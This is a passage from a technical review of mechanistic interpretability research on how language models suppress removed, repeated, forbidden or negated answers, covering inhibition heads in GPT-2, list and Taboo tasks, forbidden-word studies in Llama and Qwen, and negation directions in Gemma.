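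To check that the channels matter, the researchers edited the weights and measured an inhibition score, the attention L9H9 pays to "Mary" minus the attention it pays to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring piece of one head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, though deleting L7H3's piece alone had little effect. Keeping only the highest-scoring piece of each inhibition head lowered the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the piece with the largest sₖ lowered it to 0.04. The channel therefore carries much of the signal but not all of it, and it isn't simply the strongest part of each head.

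Since each piece writes along a single line, the researchers could also set the signal by hand. On 200 prompts, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first, they replaced the whole output of L8H10 with a multiple of its channel vector. Multiples of one sign turned L9H9 away from whichever name came first, and multiples of the other sign turned it away from whichever came second. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the prompt, so it could only have conveyed a position.

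Changing attention does not always change the answer. When the group swapped the channel's contents between closely matched prompts, the average logit difference fell by 97.5%, leaving the two names' logits nearly equal on average, but the preferred name switched in only 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose did somewhat better, reducing the difference by 111.5% and switching the preferred name in 45.1% of cases.

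Other methods of decomposing the model give compatible results. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) also found low-dimensional signals between heads that affect GPT-2's answers in the names task. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) recovered the connection from L3H0 to L8H6 with a different decomposition of the weights.

### The Laundry List task

With two names, avoiding one amounts to choosing the other. Merullo and colleagues designed the Laundry List task to see what the inhibition heads do with more candidates. A prompt lists several objects to buy and then repeats all but one of them in a new order, for example:

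> Today, I need to buy a pencil, a cup and a ball. First, I will buy the ball, then the pencil and then the

The answer is "cup". As in the boxes task, the model has to rule out some of the plausible items in the text. But nothing is removed from the list in the Laundry List task, and the model can identify the wrong answers by repetition alone. The task also rules out every item except one, while a removal instruction usually rules out one item.

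The researchers made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Shuffling the second list prevented induction heads from solving the task by continuing a repeated pattern. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as they do to a repeated name. GPT-2 small answered 64% of the three-object prompts and about half of the four-object prompts correctly, and its accuracy kept falling as the lists grew. The model was also strongly biased toward the last object.

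Adjusting the channel of one inhibition head could direct L9H9 only to the first or last object. The group then varied the channels of L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 together, trying 21 settings for each, and recorded which object L9H9 attended to most. The settings divided into regions, one for each position in the list. The regions for the first and last objects lay at opposite ends, and each extra object added a wedge between them.

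Merullo et al. next set the three channels to the region for the correct object. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, and the intervention helped less. They interpret this as a capacity limit, because the model has to fit more places into the same small space.

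The researchers had to know where the correct object was to choose the region. The improvement therefore shows that the channel can direct copying, but not that GPT-2 small can set it correctly by itself. The model's errors on short lists, where the map is still tidy, suggest that it often can't.

OPT and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also did worse on longer lists, but their performance declined more slowly. Pythia 6.9B still did well on lists of up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues didn't examine whether these larger models use the same mechanism.

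"Inhibition" may also be an imprecise name for what the channel does. Each region of the map directs the copying head to one object, so with many candidates the channel seems to select an answer at least as much as it excludes the others. Attention weights could distinguish selection from exclusion. If a signal lowers only the match between the query and "jar", the weights on "clock" and "brain" both grow, but the ratio of "clock" to "brain" stays the same. A signal that selects "clock" would increase that ratio.

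### Inhibition beyond repeated names

Inhibition heads can act on words that occur only once. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), GPT-2 Medium had to give the colour of one of three objects. It always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads attended to the colour words without favouring the wrong ones. Forcing three of these heads to attend only to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 81.5%. The copying heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour held steady or rose. Also forcing a negative head to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%, so the two kinds of suppression can work together.

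Inhibition heads and negative heads also coexist in Pythia 160M. *Talking Heads* identifies an inhibition head that acts on a copying head mainly through one channel, and Dahiya and Blondin found a negative head. In GPT-2 small, the two kinds of head affect each other's measured importance. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found that the effect of patching an inhibition head depended on the state of each negative head tested, most strongly for inhibition head L8H6 and negative head L10H7.

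Studies of other models often don't separate inhibition heads from negative heads. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) chose the five heads in each of three models that attended most strongly from the last word to the repeated name, and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy in the names task fell by 33 percentage points in Pythia 1B and by 32 in OLMo 1B. In OLMoE 1B-7B, accuracy hardly changed, but the logit difference dropped from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu calls these S-inhibition heads, but a negative head would meet the same selection criterion, and Xu even describes the heads in OLMo 1B as reducing the name's own logit. The ablation shows that the heads matter, but determining whether they work by inhibition would require measuring the copying heads' attention.

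Some evidence of this kind comes from Llama-2-7B, a smaller relative of CodeLlama-13B. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined lists in which the context either allows or discourages a repeated item. Induction heads attended strongly to the earlier mention when repetition was appropriate, but not in the control prompts. The model can therefore avoid attending strongly to a word it has already used, though the experiment doesn't identify what causes the difference in attention.

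In some tasks a model may not need inhibition, because its heads attend directly to the items that qualify. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of objects and asked, for example, which one was a fruit. Certain heads had queries that matched any fruit. When they moved those queries to a prompt asking for a vehicle, the model chose the fruit from the new list 86% of the time. Blocking 79 such heads from attending to the list cut accuracy to 22.5%, while blocking the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%.

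When the question came before the list, the model mainly used a different method, marking each item as a match or not while processing it. The model can't mark the first "jar" in a boxes prompt this way, because the removal comes later. A filter head could still work if its query matched items that remain in Box 2, but Sen Sharma and colleagues tested categories such as fruit and profession, not changes of state.

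Behavioural tests reveal less about the mechanism. *AbsenceBench* (2025) asked models to identify what was missing from a text. The models did poorly, but substantially better when placeholders marked the gaps. This fits the idea that attention works better when there is a token to attend to. A removal instruction provides such a token because it names the removed item.

### Predictions for the boxes task

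If this account applies to removal, an inhibition head at the final "the" would attend to the second "jar", where the remove tag is, and change the queries of the copying heads so that they attend less to both mentions of "jar". Deleting the tag would stop the signal and restore "jar" to the answer, as it did in the experiments by Tang and colleagues.

On this account, inhibition can remove the copying heads' support for "jar", but it can't push its logit below the neutral baseline, the value it would have if those heads ignored "jar". A copying head adds roughly *ag* to the logit, where *a* is the head's total attention to "jar" and *g* is what the head would add if it attended to nothing else. If *g* is 6 and *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the contribution shrinks from 3.0 to 0.6. It can't become negative, because neither *a* nor *g* can. A negative head could push the logit below the baseline.

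The measured suppression fits this account reasonably well. The logits of most other items rose while that of "jar" stayed about the same on average, as they would if the copying heads added to the logit of every item except "jar". The account also fits the larger drop in rank for items in or near the queried box, which presumably receive more of the copying heads' attention to begin with and so can lose more of it.

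But the copying heads fully support "jar" in the prompt without the removal instruction, so that prompt is not a neutral baseline. Losing that support should lower the logit of "jar". If the average stays flat, something else must have raised the logit, and that rise could equally hide the effect of a negative head.

Measuring attention would be more informative. Tang and colleagues identified 45 heads in CodeLlama-13B that copy items from the initial description. If the account is right, these heads should attend less to the two mentions of "jar" after "Remove the jar from Box 2" than after a sentence that mentions the jar but leaves it in place. No published study appears to have measured this for removal.

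In GPT-2 small, inhibition heads send signals about both a word's position and the word itself, and the position signal is stronger. If inhibition heads are responsible here, they probably rely more on the word signal. A position signal would steer the copying heads away from one particular "jar" and leave a second "jar" in another box available, while a word signal would steer them away from every "jar" in the text. The evidence from CodeLlama-13B favors the word signal, because the model often dropped the second "jar" too, and patching in the removed item's position in the list rarely changed the answer.

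*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) found that a common automated method missed some S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small because each received a low score by itself. A search for heads that steer attention away from a removed item could miss them for the same reason if it ranks heads one at a time.

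## Suppression shared among attention heads and MLPs

Researchers have not found a head that lowers a removed item's logit, or one that steers attention away from the item. One possible reason is that many heads and MLPs each lower the logit of "jar" slightly, so none of them stands out in a search. The evidence for shared suppression comes from two related tasks, one where a model has to leave out an answer it has already given and one where the prompt forbids a word.

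### Listing answers without repeating one

After a model has listed "Paris" as a city in France, whatever led it to that answer could easily lead it there again, because the answer is still correct. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct avoid such repetition. They asked the models to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, using three wordings of each request. They analysed only the lists with three correct answers, which made up about 70% of the city lists but only 9% to 14% of the song and film lists.

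They considered two possible mechanisms. As in the names task, inhibition heads could steer later heads away from "Paris", so that they don't raise its logit. Alternatively, the model could raise the logits of all the cities and then lower those it has already used. To find out, Yan and Jia computed what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer add to the logits at the last token before the next answer. They found that the models promote first and then suppress:

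1. In the middle layers, attention brings information about the country to the last position, which raises the logit of "France".
2. From the middle layers onward, MLPs raise the logits of all three cities, including any that the model has already listed.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the logits of the listed cities, and the MLPs' contributions to those cities fall too.
4. In the final layers, attention and MLPs raise the answers' logits again, especially those of cities not yet listed.

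Studies of individual MLP units have found a similar order. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes late units that raise or lower the logits of a related set of tokens, such as single-digit numbers. Those that lower logits usually come in later layers than those that raise them. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that such suppression units are densest in the final layers of every model studied.

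### Tracing the suppression to the earlier answer

The totals for each layer don't show which words in the prompt cause the drop. Yan and Jia therefore developed Token Lens, which isolates the part of a layer's attention output that comes from a chosen word. For "Paris", it computes

t = Σₕ Wₕ Σⱼ aₕ(j) vₕ(j),

where *h* runs over the layer's heads and *j* over the tokens of "Paris". The weight aₕ(j) is the attention that head *h* pays to token *j* from the last position, vₕ(j) is the value vector there, and Wₕ is the matrix through which the head writes to the residual stream. Applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to t gives the amount that attending to "Paris" adds to each logit.

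In the last few layers, this amount was negative for "Paris" itself. Attention to a previous answer therefore lowers that answer's logit directly, as in copy suppression. This goes further than the evidence from Llama-2-7B in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, where induction heads didn't attend to a word the model had no reason to repeat.

To test the MLPs, Yan and Jia used attention knockout to block the last position from attending to "Paris" in every layer, then subtracted the MLPs' new contributions to the logits from the normal ones. In late layers, the difference was negative for "Paris", meaning that the MLPs lowered its logit relative to the knockout run when the last position could attend to it. Yan and Jia conclude that the MLPs amplify the suppression from attention.

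However, an MLP can produce a negative difference while still raising the logit of "Paris". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it adds 1.0 to the logit normally and 1.8 after the knockout. The difference is −0.8, but the MLP raises the logit both times. Since the MLPs promoted all three answers through much of the network, some of the amplification could come from MLPs raising the logits less, rather than lowering them.

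MLPs could also lower "Paris" for a more general reason. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that late MLPs often reduce the probability of whichever token is most likely. But this damping doesn't easily explain why MLPs lowered "Paris" less in Yan and Jia's knockout experiment, where the model couldn't attend to the earlier "Paris". Late attention then no longer lowers the "Paris" logit, so "Paris" should come closer to being the most likely token, and a damping MLP should lower it more.

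Attending to "Paris" also helps the model find a new answer. The knockout difference was positive for cities not yet listed, so the MLPs raise "Lyon" more when the model can attend to "Paris". If removal works in a similar way, blocking attention to "jar" could both raise "jar" and lower "clock". The difference between their logits would then overstate how much the model was suppressing "jar".

In the late layers, attention to "France" also lowered the logit of "France", even though the model had never given it as an answer. The late layers may therefore generally tend to lower the logits of words already in the text. Like copy suppression, such a tendency alone could not explain why the model prefers "clock" to "jar".

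### Whether the same heads promote and suppress

Yan and Jia also examined whether some heads specialise in promotion and others in suppression. For each prompt, they measured each head's contributions to the logits of "France" and the three answers, and compared them with the average contribution across the heads in its layer. They classed a head as promoting if any of the four contributions was more than one standard deviation above the average, and as suppressing if any was more than one standard deviation below, so a head could be both.

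Heads that often promoted also tended to suppress often, while most heads had fairly low rates of both. Yan and Jia suggest that promotion and suppression may not be independent. However, a head that writes large vectors will often be far from the average in both directions, so the correlation may partly reflect the size of the heads' outputs. A head that always raises "France" and always lowers "Paris" would also count as both promoting and suppressing, even though its effect on each word never changes.

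Negative contributions are common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work by Oskin on 18 models, in which the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those in its favour. We therefore learn little from finding components that lower the logit of "Paris" unless we have a comparison. Yan and Jia provide one by showing that late attention lowers the logits of cities already listed and raises those of the others.

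The main results also held when the models listed five films, but the researchers couldn't collect enough correct lists of ten to extend the tests to that length. Because they left out incorrect lists, they can't say whether weaker suppression causes repetition.

### A forbidden answer

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one that studied the names task) tested the chat versions of Llama-2 on pairs of prompts that differed only in the forbidden word. In one pair, the model had to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" truthfully and in one word. One prompt forbade "California", while the other forbade "Florida", so the model could still give the right answer.

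The researchers kept only facts that the model knew and for which the ban lowered the odds of the right answer at least a hundredfold. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the odds fell more than a thousandfold on average.

They divided the final vector of this model into 1,057 parts: the starting vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and the outputs of 32 MLPs. To score each part, they took its output from the prompt that forbids "California" and inserted it into the sum from the prompt that forbids "Florida". If rⱼ is the normal output of part *j* and rᵢ′ is the inserted output of part *i*, the score is the average over many facts of

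L( rᵢ′ + Σ rⱼ ) − L( Σ rⱼ ),

where the sum in the first term leaves out part *i*. L is the log odds of the right answer, log( p / (1 − p) ), that the model would compute from the vector in brackets. A strongly negative score means that the part contributes a lot to suppressing "California".

Inserting the outputs of the 35 highest-ranked components lowered the odds as much as inserting all 1,057. Those 35 were 28 attention heads and 7 MLPs. In the 13-billion-parameter model 36 components were enough, and in the 70-billion-parameter model 34 were, although both models have many more components in total.

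The effects of the other 1,022 components add up to roughly zero, but some of these components counteract the suppression. The count of 35 leaves out any inhibition heads, because the method keeps every other component's output fixed, so the whole mechanism is probably larger.

These components don't all work in the same way. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the remaining heads. Their weights also tended to lower the logit of whatever word they attended to. But the differences among them were large:

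| Head in Llama-2-7B | Attention to the forbidden word | Average effect on an attended word's own logit, relative to other words |
|---|---|---|
| L18H9, the most important | 57.1% | −2.5 |
| L31H27, also among the 35 | 0.04% | −0.4 |

L31H27 attends very little to the forbidden word, so it must contribute in some other way. Another head, L19H13, attends to the word more and suppresses it more, but wasn't among the 35.

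Some of the heads also follow unreliable rules, attending to certain words even when the prompt forbids a different one. The important heads attended to the forbidden word more when it was the right answer than when it was not, so their attention can't depend on the instruction alone. Tony Wang and colleagues tried to work out how a suppressing head finds its target, but couldn't fully explain even one head. They concluded that the model relies on messy heuristics, though they suggested that stronger models might have simpler mechanisms, or that heads and MLPs may be the wrong units to study.

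When the prompt forbade a word, the model usually answered with the next word in its original ranking that wasn't a variant of the forbidden one. For example, if the ranking without the ban was "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", the model would usually answer "Tennis" when "Football" was forbidden. This would be expected if the model lowers the logits of the forbidden word and its close variants and leaves the order of the other words unchanged. Promoting one particular rival would not generally have this result. The same check could be applied to the boxes task by testing whether the model's answer after an item is removed is usually the one that ranked just below that item before the removal.

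### When forbidden words come out anyway

Suppression must overcome whatever made the word likely. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts, including simple facts and idioms such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the", where the expected word is "bush". Rana first measured P₀, the probability of the expected word without a ban, then told the model not to use the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

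| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 43.9% |

Rana summarised the trend with the curve

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀)),

which rises from about 5% when P₀ is 0 to 45% when it is 1. Individual prompts vary widely around this curve. Among prompts where the word was very likely, the ban cut its average probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when it worked, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it failed. Some of this contrast is automatic, as Rana notes, because a failure requires the word to remain likely.

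Naming the forbidden word in the instruction sometimes makes it more likely. This happened in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. Because there were three times as many successes overall, the model still obeyed on most of these prompts (about 240, compared with 170 failures). By these figures, it broke the rule on 41% of the prompts where the ban raised the word's probability and on 22% of the others. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not" in about 90% of both failures and successes, so this attention pattern did not distinguish the two. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Rana had not checked how common such signs were among successes. Rana reran all the experiments for the corrected version of November 2026.

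In the last layers, attention and MLPs worked against each other. For words with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the final layer made these average contributions to the forbidden word's logit after the ban:

| Outcome | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoided the word | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| The model used the word | −0.8 | +12.4 |

Attention lowers the word's logit, but the MLP raises it far more, even when the model obeys. The difference between success and failure is about 0.4 for attention's contribution and 2.8 for the MLP's. Without the ban, the contributions were almost the same for both groups of prompts. So in this layer, a successful ban seems to depend more on the MLP raising the word's logit less than on attention lowering it. These figures don't include the MLP's contributions to other words, so part of the difference may be a general shift in all the logits.

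Rana also used activation patching on 250 prompts, replacing the vector at the last position after a chosen layer with the one from the prompt without the ban. In successes, patching after the final layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, which is the whole effect of the ban, since no layers remain to change the output. Patching after layer 25, two layers earlier, raised it by at most 0.07, so the last two layers can recreate most of the suppression, presumably by attending to the instruction again. But replacing the attention output of any one layer changed the probability by no more than 0.10, so the suppression doesn't seem to depend on a single layer's attention.

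Rana tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters. Newer models still break related rules, though some rarely do. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) included tests with a forbidden letter. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the letter in the content of 566 answers, Claude 4.7 Opus in 72 and GPT-5.5 in 8. Most of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro were refusals that contained the letter.

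### The avoided concept remains readable

A model can avoid a word while its internal activations still carry the concept. Two studies are named after a psychology experiment in which trying not to think of a white bear made people think of it more. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati used a probe to recover an avoided concept from Llama-3.1-8B, even after excluding answers that named it. The probe also worked in three model families when the prompt only described the concept, as in "a large white mammal", so it wasn't just detecting the word. This evidence is correlational, though.

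In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured output probabilities instead. They switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and found that 29.7% suppressed the forbidden word, 26.7% made it more likely and the rest had little effect. A few middle-layer heads had by far the largest effects. The early layers mostly suppressed the word, whereas Yan and Jia found suppression in the last layers of the same model. The two studies used different tasks and different methods. Switching off an early head also changes everything that depends on it, while Yan and Jia measured only what each layer adds directly to the logits.

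Mann's group also reports that forbidden words become more likely just after the ban. But their main measure compares this moment with a later one, after up to 1,024 tokens of other text. A recent mention of the word could produce the same difference without any ban.

### Forbidden words and removed items

A ban and a removal make a word wrong for different reasons. California is still the state with the Golden Gate Bridge when the prompt forbids naming it, and Paris is still a French city after the model has listed it. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model may still say "jar", but the jar is no longer in the box. Ramnauth and Scassellati similarly distinguish negation, which changes what is true, from an instruction to avoid a concept. Removal is closer to negation in this sense.

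A ban can require a model to keep using the forbidden concept. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using several closely related ones. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 91% of cards when the prompt listed the forbidden words, but on only about 56% when the researchers instead steered its activations away from the forbidden concepts without listing the words. Similarly, a model that has removed the jar from Box 2 may still need information about the jar, for instance to answer a question about what someone took out. A probe that can still detect the jar therefore doesn't show that the removal failed.

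The tasks also differ in what makes the wrong word likely. "Bush" is a likely end to the proverb because of what the model learned in training, and late MLPs seem to contribute much of that support. In the boxes task, support for "jar" comes mainly from heads that copy items from the prompt, since nothing in training makes a jar the natural content of Box 2. Suppression may therefore depend less on reducing the MLPs' support for the wrong word, and more on attention, than it does in Rana's prompts.

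Yet models sometimes act as if removing an item banned its name. In the two-jar prompts of Tang and colleagues, CodeLlama-13B often left out the remaining jar, which a rule against saying "jar" would explain. One could test for such a rule by following the removal with "The item that someone took out of Box 2 is the", where the correct answer is "jar". If the model suppresses the word regardless of the question, it should do worse on this prompt than on a similar one about an item that someone only looked at.

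*Forbidden Facts* also suggests a more direct test. CodeLlama-13B and the 13B chat model both come from Llama-2-13B, so researchers could take the 36 components that suppress forbidden answers in the chat model, average them out in CodeLlama-13B, and see whether it starts naming removed items. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the extra training on code may have changed what those components do. Ranking the components again in CodeLlama-13B would be safer, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the instruction removes the jar or the clock. If it took a few dozen components to reproduce the drop in the logit of "jar", removal would be spread across the model about as widely as the suppression of forbidden answers, even if it used different heads.

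## The view that alternatives are promoted instead: evidence from negation

A model can leave out "jar" without lowering its logit, provided it raises the logit of "clock" far enough. The evidence for this kind of mechanism comes mostly from negation. Almost any animal except an amphibian such as "frog" correctly completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", so a model could lower the logits of amphibian words, raise those of other words, or do both. Two studies from 2026 traced how models handle such prompts. Both found that promoting alternatives plays a large role, but they differ on what happens to the excluded answer.

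The idea is older. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) measured how much the MLPs of a GPT-2 model add to the scores of leading tokens in Wikipedia text. When an MLP moved the eventual answer into first place, its ten strongest units each added 1.3 to that token's score on average. When an MLP moved a token out of first place, they each added 0.1 on average, with increases about as large as decreases. Tokens mostly lost first place because other tokens' scores rose above theirs. However, some units in the last layers strongly lowered the leading token's score, and ordinary Wikipedia text doesn't include instructions to exclude a word.

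### Suppression and construction

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues set out two hypotheses in *How Language Models Process Negation* for how a model names an animal that is not an amphibian. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the logits of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which combines with "animal" to raise the logits of correct answers such as "dog".

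They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. The affirmative partner of the example above is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". Six base models of around seven billion parameters gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts, but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet "not" moved the difference between the two logits in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, though often not far enough to change which answer had the higher logit. Like any logit difference, this measure can't show which hypothesis is right.

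### Cutting the last token off from the text

To find the layers responsible, Zhou's group used an ablation called Attention Sink, an attention knockout that lets the last token attend only to itself and the first token. The first token marks the beginning of the text and carries no information about the question. Heads tend to attend to it when no other position is relevant. In these prompts, the two permitted positions already received between 64% and 80% of the last token's attention, averaged over all heads. The ablation therefore blocks information from every other position while leaving the model in a fairly normal state.

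Applying it from a chosen layer to the end of the network raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B, and the other four models improved too. These gains are slightly overstated because each starting layer was chosen for its accuracy on the same prompts. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network. Some later heads, which Zhou and colleagues call shortcut heads, evidently raise the logit of "frog" because it goes with "amphibian", whether or not the prompt negates it. Zhou and colleagues also tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 and found that accuracy on negated prompts first fell during training and then partly recovered, a pattern similar to the Pythia models' early preference for a repeated name.

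The ablation gave a different result when it covered only a few layers at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when the ablation was around layer 14, rose when it was around layer 17, and changed little when it was much later. The heads around layer 14 therefore seem to bring in the information needed to process negation, and the shortcut heads around layer 17 seem to counteract them.

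Path patching also pointed to the middle layers. Zhou's group took the attention outputs at the last token of the affirmative prompt and inserted them into the run on the negated prompt, a few layers at a time. They kept the attention weights of the other layers fixed but let the MLPs recompute their outputs, and counted how often the model's preference flipped from the correct answer to the wrong one. An inserted output could cause a flip by adding support for "frog", even if the output it replaced had contributed nothing. Attention Sink avoids this problem because it only removes information.

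### What the middle layers write

Neither intervention shows whether the middle layers raise "dog" or lower "frog", so Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 and listed the ten tokens each output raised most. They asked another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to mark the tokens related to the negated phrase. The lists included "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for places that are not near the ocean. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer's list contained such a token. They did the same with the ten tokens each output lowered most, and found words related to the negated concept itself in more than 30% of examples. Both kinds of evidence peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that models use both mechanisms and rely more on construction.

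The comparison of 80% with 30% is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages count prompts in which a labeller found a related word, so they don't measure how much either mechanism changes the answer. The counting also favours construction, because "not an amphibian" covers far more words than "amphibian". A chance match is therefore more likely, and the labeller has ninety tokens per prompt in which to find one. The labelling instructions exclude speculative links, but their worked example relates "remaining" to "not biodegradable". The count could also miss suppression, since an output could lower the logit of "frog" by two without putting it among the ten most lowered tokens in the vocabulary.

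Labelling the lists from the affirmative prompts in the same way would provide a baseline. A causal comparison would require removing the promoting and demoting parts of layer 14's output separately and measuring how each removal changes the two logits.

Later MLPs seem largely responsible for turning the constructed representation into an answer. Zhou's group looked for MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B that favoured the correct answer over the wrong one more strongly when the prompt contained "not". Most were in layers 17 to 25. The researchers broke down the outputs of these MLPs with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a vector as a sum of a few features. In a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature raised the logits of "Windows" and ".exe". The tokens that such features lowered were mostly uninterpretable, which again suggests promotion rather than suppression.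 But the researchers inspected about 20 prompts and found only 13 interpretable features, in eight of those prompts.

### Negated questions in current models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Their 105,048 pairs cover facts, reasoning and images. For the questions a model answered correctly, they checked whether it answered the negated version differently. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 48.0% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%, and six open models in 28.9% to 62.6%. The new answers were usually of the right kind, such as another city.

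Some of the failures may come from how the questions are worded. Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a cooperative reader might assume "not" was a mistake. The checks on the dataset required questions to be grammatical and unambiguous, but did not require them to sound natural.

Models wrongly repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. They also tended to have a favourite answer for each kind of negated question, and they changed their answer less often when that favourite was the one they had to avoid. A model that used its knowledge of the right answer to decide what to exclude shouldn't have this second weakness.

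### The negation direction

For the internal analysis, Yoon and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B and selected cases where it had successfully changed its answer. They first traced the route from "not" to the last token by swapping parts of the attention output between the two questions. Most of the effect of "not" reached the last token through other words. Swapping what the last token received directly from "not" moved the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities only 1.3% of the way back to its original value. Swapping what it received from the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", moved the gap up to 21.9% of the way.

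At the last token, "not" shifts the residual stream in nearly the same direction whatever the question. In the middle layers, the average cosine similarity between an individual shift and the mean shift reached 0.85, where 1 means identical directions. Because the shift is so similar across questions about capitals, colours and people, it can't contain much information about the particular new answer and must act mostly as a general signal that later layers turn into an answer. When Yoon's group subtracted the mean shift from the last token's vector, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

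That figure comes from the best layer of one model. The effect was much weaker in two of the others, though the layers compared here were not always the best ones for each model:

| Model | Original answer without the subtraction | Original answer after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |

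Steering the Gemma models equally far in a random direction would probably not have worked. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports a similar control from a translation experiment in which researchers added or removed negation by steering Gemma and Qwen models along a direction. Random directions of equal length never added a negation and removed one in at most 8% of cases.

### Less retrieval and more favourites

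Yoon and colleagues found three changes in the layers after this signal. Some heads attend less to the words that lead to the original answer, such as "Spain". Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and raise the scores of cities in general. Certain MLP neurons then raise the scores of particular cities, such as "Paris", and these are mostly the same cities whichever one the model has to avoid.

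The first change is a clear case of withheld support. When negation succeeded in two sets of factual questions, head L31H13 placed 36.3% of its attention on the answer-related words in the ordinary version and 8.6% in the negated version. The head normally helps to retrieve "Madrid", and "not" reduces that help. Inhibition heads have a similar effect in the names task.

However, this reduction explains little of the change in the answer. The table shows what happened when Yoon's group intervened on successful negations. Restoring a component means giving it the value it had in the ordinary question.

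| Intervention in Gemma 3 12B | Change in the original answer's log-probability | Change in the new answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Restore what L31H13 takes from the answer-related words | +0.13 | −0.03 |
| Restore the whole output of five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 |
| Restore both the five heads and the neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 |
| Double the neurons' response to "not" | −8.26 | −1.06 |

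The five heads have a substantial effect, far larger than that of random heads from the same layers. But some of them raise the answer category, so withheld support can't explain all of their effect.

The last row is the most puzzling, because doubling the response of neurons that supposedly promote the new answer lowers that answer's log-probability slightly and the original answer's far more. Yoon and colleagues attribute the result mainly to suppression of the original answer. Log-probabilities can't establish this, because a word's log-probability also falls when other words' logits rise. Suppose that the logit of "Paris" is four points higher than that of "Madrid" and no other word matters. If the gap grows by 7.2 points, as it did here on average, the log-probability of "Madrid" drops by about 7.2 and that of "Paris" rises by less than 0.02, whether the neurons lowered the logit of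 "Madrid" or raised that of "Paris". In the experiment both answers lost probability, so other words must have gained some.

### Why negation fails

When the model failed and repeated its answer, the same head, L31H13, still responded, but its attention to the answer-related words fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. One possible explanation for the failure is that the model still retrieves too much of "Madrid".

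Yoon's group tested this on 606 failures. They took the five heads whose attention to the answer-related words usually dropped most and removed their remaining input from these words. The model still repeated its answer in 94.9% of cases. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" reduced repetition to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. Intervening on matched random components had little effect. So the smaller drop in attention accompanies failure but explains little of it, at least in these heads. The selected heads also supported the original answer no more in failures than in successes.

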